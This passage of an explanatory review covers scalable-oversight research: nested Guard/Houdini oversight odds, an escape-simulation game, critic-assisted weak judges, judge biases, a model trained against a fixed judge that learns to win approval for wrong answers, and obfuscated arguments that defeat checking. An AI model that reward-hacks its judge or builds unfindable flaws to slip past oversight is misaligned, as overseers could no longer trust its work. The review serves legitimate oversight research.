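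Engels and colleagues also consider oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and α is 1 for both. A Houdini with 400 more points of general ability is then an even match, and direct oversight works 50% of the time. With one model in between, the Guard has a 200-point advantage at each of two stages. It wins each stage 76% of the time and both 58% of the time. With two models in between, this falls to 56%, because the extra stage is one more chance to fail.

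They fitted the formula to four games and estimated the success rate for a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of stages:

| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a planted fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

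At this gap, the estimate for debate is far higher than those for the other games, but less than two percentage points above chance. A judge who picked sides at random would win 50% of the time, whereas a random player would almost never win the other games.

For human judges, the slopes matter more than these estimates. People's general ability will not rise with the models', so they need a game in which stronger Houdinis have no advantage. In one set of debates, on questions designed to catch common misconceptions, the debaters' ratings stayed flat as their general ability rose. Engels and colleagues expected this because each debater faces an opponent who argues against it. If the same were true with human judges, a success rate measured today would also hold for stronger debaters. But the researchers only prompted the models to deceive, rather than training them to, and the estimates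 assume that the straight lines continue beyond the models they tested.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A judge can be much worse than a system at solving problems and still be good at checking the system's answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines this with five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer, a copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and the weaker model judged. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer with no critic.

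The table gives the change in macro-F1, a score that weights performance on right and wrong answers equally. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Stronger model / judge | Problems solved alone | Gain from critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
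| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped across the widest gap in solving ability, 50 points, and did not help across one of the narrowest. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge then checked what it had said. With only five pairs, other differences between the models could explain the pattern. The first gain in the table also fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

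Elasky and colleagues give an example of each outcome. One program had to build a tree, or branching network, of *n* points whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge reworked the sample cases and accepted the program. When the critic named the true minimum, the judge tried three points with a total of three, saw that the total had to be at least five, and rejected the program. In the other example, a critic correctly said that a program failed when *n* was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection.

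In the three successful pairs, the critic's first message provided almost all the benefit. Judges who saw the full debate and judges who saw only the opening statements agreed on 94% to 99% of verdicts. False accepts fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejects hardly changed. If the same held for people, an overseer could read one critique, skip the rebuttals, and use the time saved to check the objection.

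Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, are less optimistic about debate when the judge is less capable than the debaters. They argue that hiding a text from the judge is a poor substitute for a gap in ability. On expert-level questions where two stronger models disagreed, weak judges were right 49.2% of the time after a standard debate, and 62.1% of the time when the models instead looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers.

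The theory behind the method assumes that the judge almost always accepts an answer the two models agree on. When the models usually reach agreement, accuracy depends mainly on them and very little on the judge. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are broadly honest, so the result does not show that a weak judge could oversee a stronger, deceptive model.

### What a model judge shares with a hurried person

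Human and model judges are both vulnerable to arguments that merely look good. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analyses 194 explanations that people gave for their verdicts on debates. In each debate, one side had a planted advantage unrelated to the truth, such as greater length. Only 13 explanations alluded to the advantage, and eight of those judges still chose the side that had it, about the same rate as among judges who didn't notice it. Model judges also tend to favour longer arguments, which becomes a serious problem when other models are trained against them.

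Extra time probably affects human and model judges differently. A hurried reader can use another ten minutes to read more of the story. The nearest equivalent for a model is to let it write out its reasoning before answering, but in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues this usually made no difference or lowered accuracy. They suspect that it led weak judges to disregard the debaters' better reasoning. Limiting a model's reasoning is therefore a doubtful way to simulate a person's time limit.

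Models may also have the right answers before a debate starts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before a debate and 79% after it, a drop that chance could explain. The human judges started at 41%, so they had far more room to improve. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told some models to hold a false belief about the topic. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. But unlike people, who can be persuaded out of a false belief, these models may have kept theirs just because they were following instructions.

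Several copies of one model are also less useful than several people. Majority votes by small groups of people were right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. Panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve significantly, and the larger panels were not reliably better than the smaller ones. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote corrects few of them.

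A small experiment described on an online forum suggests that a little checking can make a model a worse judge. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented worlds. The judge could not read the worlds' descriptions, but it could ask another model that had access to them to check a limited number of factual claims.

| Claims the judge could check | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
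| Dishonest side won, 70B judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Dishonest side won, 8B judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Sometimes the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of the argument. In other cases, the fact-checking model wrongly labeled a claim false when it was at least roughly true, which discredited the honest debater.

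Most of the figures come from 318 debates, three per question, but the figure for 20 checks comes from only 39. All the models came from one family, and one of the two problems was partly a fault in the fact-checker. The smaller judge's increase from no checks to one could easily be due to chance. Even so, the larger judge's results are a reason not to assume that accuracy rises steadily with effort. People can make a similar mistake, as when Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in wrong answers after researching them.

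### Systems trained against the judge

The third extrapolation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same while the system learns what the judge accepts. There is little reason to expect this. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and a system can predict which ones. If the system generates five wrong answers to a question, and each independently has a 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 83%, rising to 97% with ten. The judge would then accept more of the wrong answers it sees, without having become worse at judging, because the system selects the ones that will pass.

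Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of change in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition maths problems, and its only reward was approval from a judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was kept fixed. As training continued, the judge approved more of the model's solutions, but fewer of the solutions were correct. An evaluator who saw only the approval rate would have thought the model was improving.

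In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which was more useful because nobody could tell when to stop training without an answer key.

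The critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. When they used a still weaker judge, the model trained without a critic learned to exploit the judge faster. Debate needed an extra round, in which the solver answered the critic, to make up for the weaker judge.

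That last result limits what we can conclude from the tests in which rebuttals made no difference. Those tests used models that had not trained against the judge, while here an extra reply helped protect a weak judge during training. Leaving out rebuttals to save a reviewer's time today could therefore remove a protection that matters once systems start to adapt to the judge.

The capability gap in the training experiment was modest. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, eight points below the trained model's best score. The experiment also had no human judges. It shows that a critic can slow the loss of accuracy under training, but not how much time a person would need to accurately judge a system that had trained against people.

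### Flaws that neither side can find

Even an honest critic can only help if it can find the error. When people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that contained a fatal error, and neither debater knew where it was. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. The earlier example of a huge number whose factors nobody can find has the same structure, but in the physics debates people produced such arguments in ordinary language.

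The debater starts with a wrong answer and picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim supports the answer, then supports the claim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the argument probably rests on several false claims, but the debater doesn't know which ones.

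The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it and one who doesn't, and almost any step the judge picks will be correct.

More judging time hardly helps. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, one of them is false, and a person can check one step a minute without making mistakes. After eight hours, they have checked 480 steps and have a 4.8% chance of having found the false one. Otherwise, they have found nothing wrong, just as with a sound argument. Checking every step would take 167 hours, and an AI system could easily write a longer argument. Judges' accuracy would stay close to chance for days, even if the same judges did very well on ordinary errors in ten minutes.

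Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can establish an argument only if the argument is small enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. If it is small enough, someone could check every step without a debate. The later protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has a guarantee for the honest side that covers robust arguments but not fragile ones.

Many important decisions may not have arguments of either kind. Experts are often justifiably 90% confident in something but can't write out steps that a layperson could verify in a reasonable time. Their confidence may rest on experience with many similar cases, and a stronger AI system could know things in much the same way. In the programming experiments, the critic could name an input on which the program failed, so success there is little evidence about arguments in which nobody can find the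 flaw.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proof is the clearest case in which people can rely on an argument far too long for them to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result by computer (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

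At ten seconds a line, a person would take about 47,000 hours to read the proof, or more than 20 years of full-time work, but nobody has to read it. People do need to check that the formal statement, including its definitions and any assumptions, expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and that the checking program works. If someone had defined a key function wrongly, the program could have accepted a valid proof of a different claim.

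The time people need depends on the statement and the checker, not on the length of the proof or the ability of the system that wrote it. All three extrapolations are therefore much less of a problem. A longer proof adds work only for the computer. The same program checks every step even if the author is more capable or more dishonest, so an obfuscated argument fails at its false step.

### Judgments that no program can check

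Much of what people would want to know about an advanced AI system can't be stated formally and checked. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers plans in which AI agents do safety research and people use it to decide whether the next system is safe. This research depends on what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where success has no clear criteria and human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model shows about whether a new system is secretly pursuing its own goals.

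Splitting the work into smaller questions may not be enough. Most proposals for scalable oversight assume that a person can answer the last question correctly, but even experts will disagree on some of the smaller questions. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though nobody yet knows how often this is true of safety research.

Reviewers must then combine the answers, and the errors may be correlated because the agents share training, the reviewers share biases, or the studies share assumptions. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a system is safe, and each had a 20% chance of reaching that conclusion if the system were dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would be wrong about a dangerous system is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one assumption, and the 20% is the chance that this assumption misleads them,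 the chance is still 20%. A reviewer could spend a day on each study without finding a mistake, because the problem is the assumption they share.
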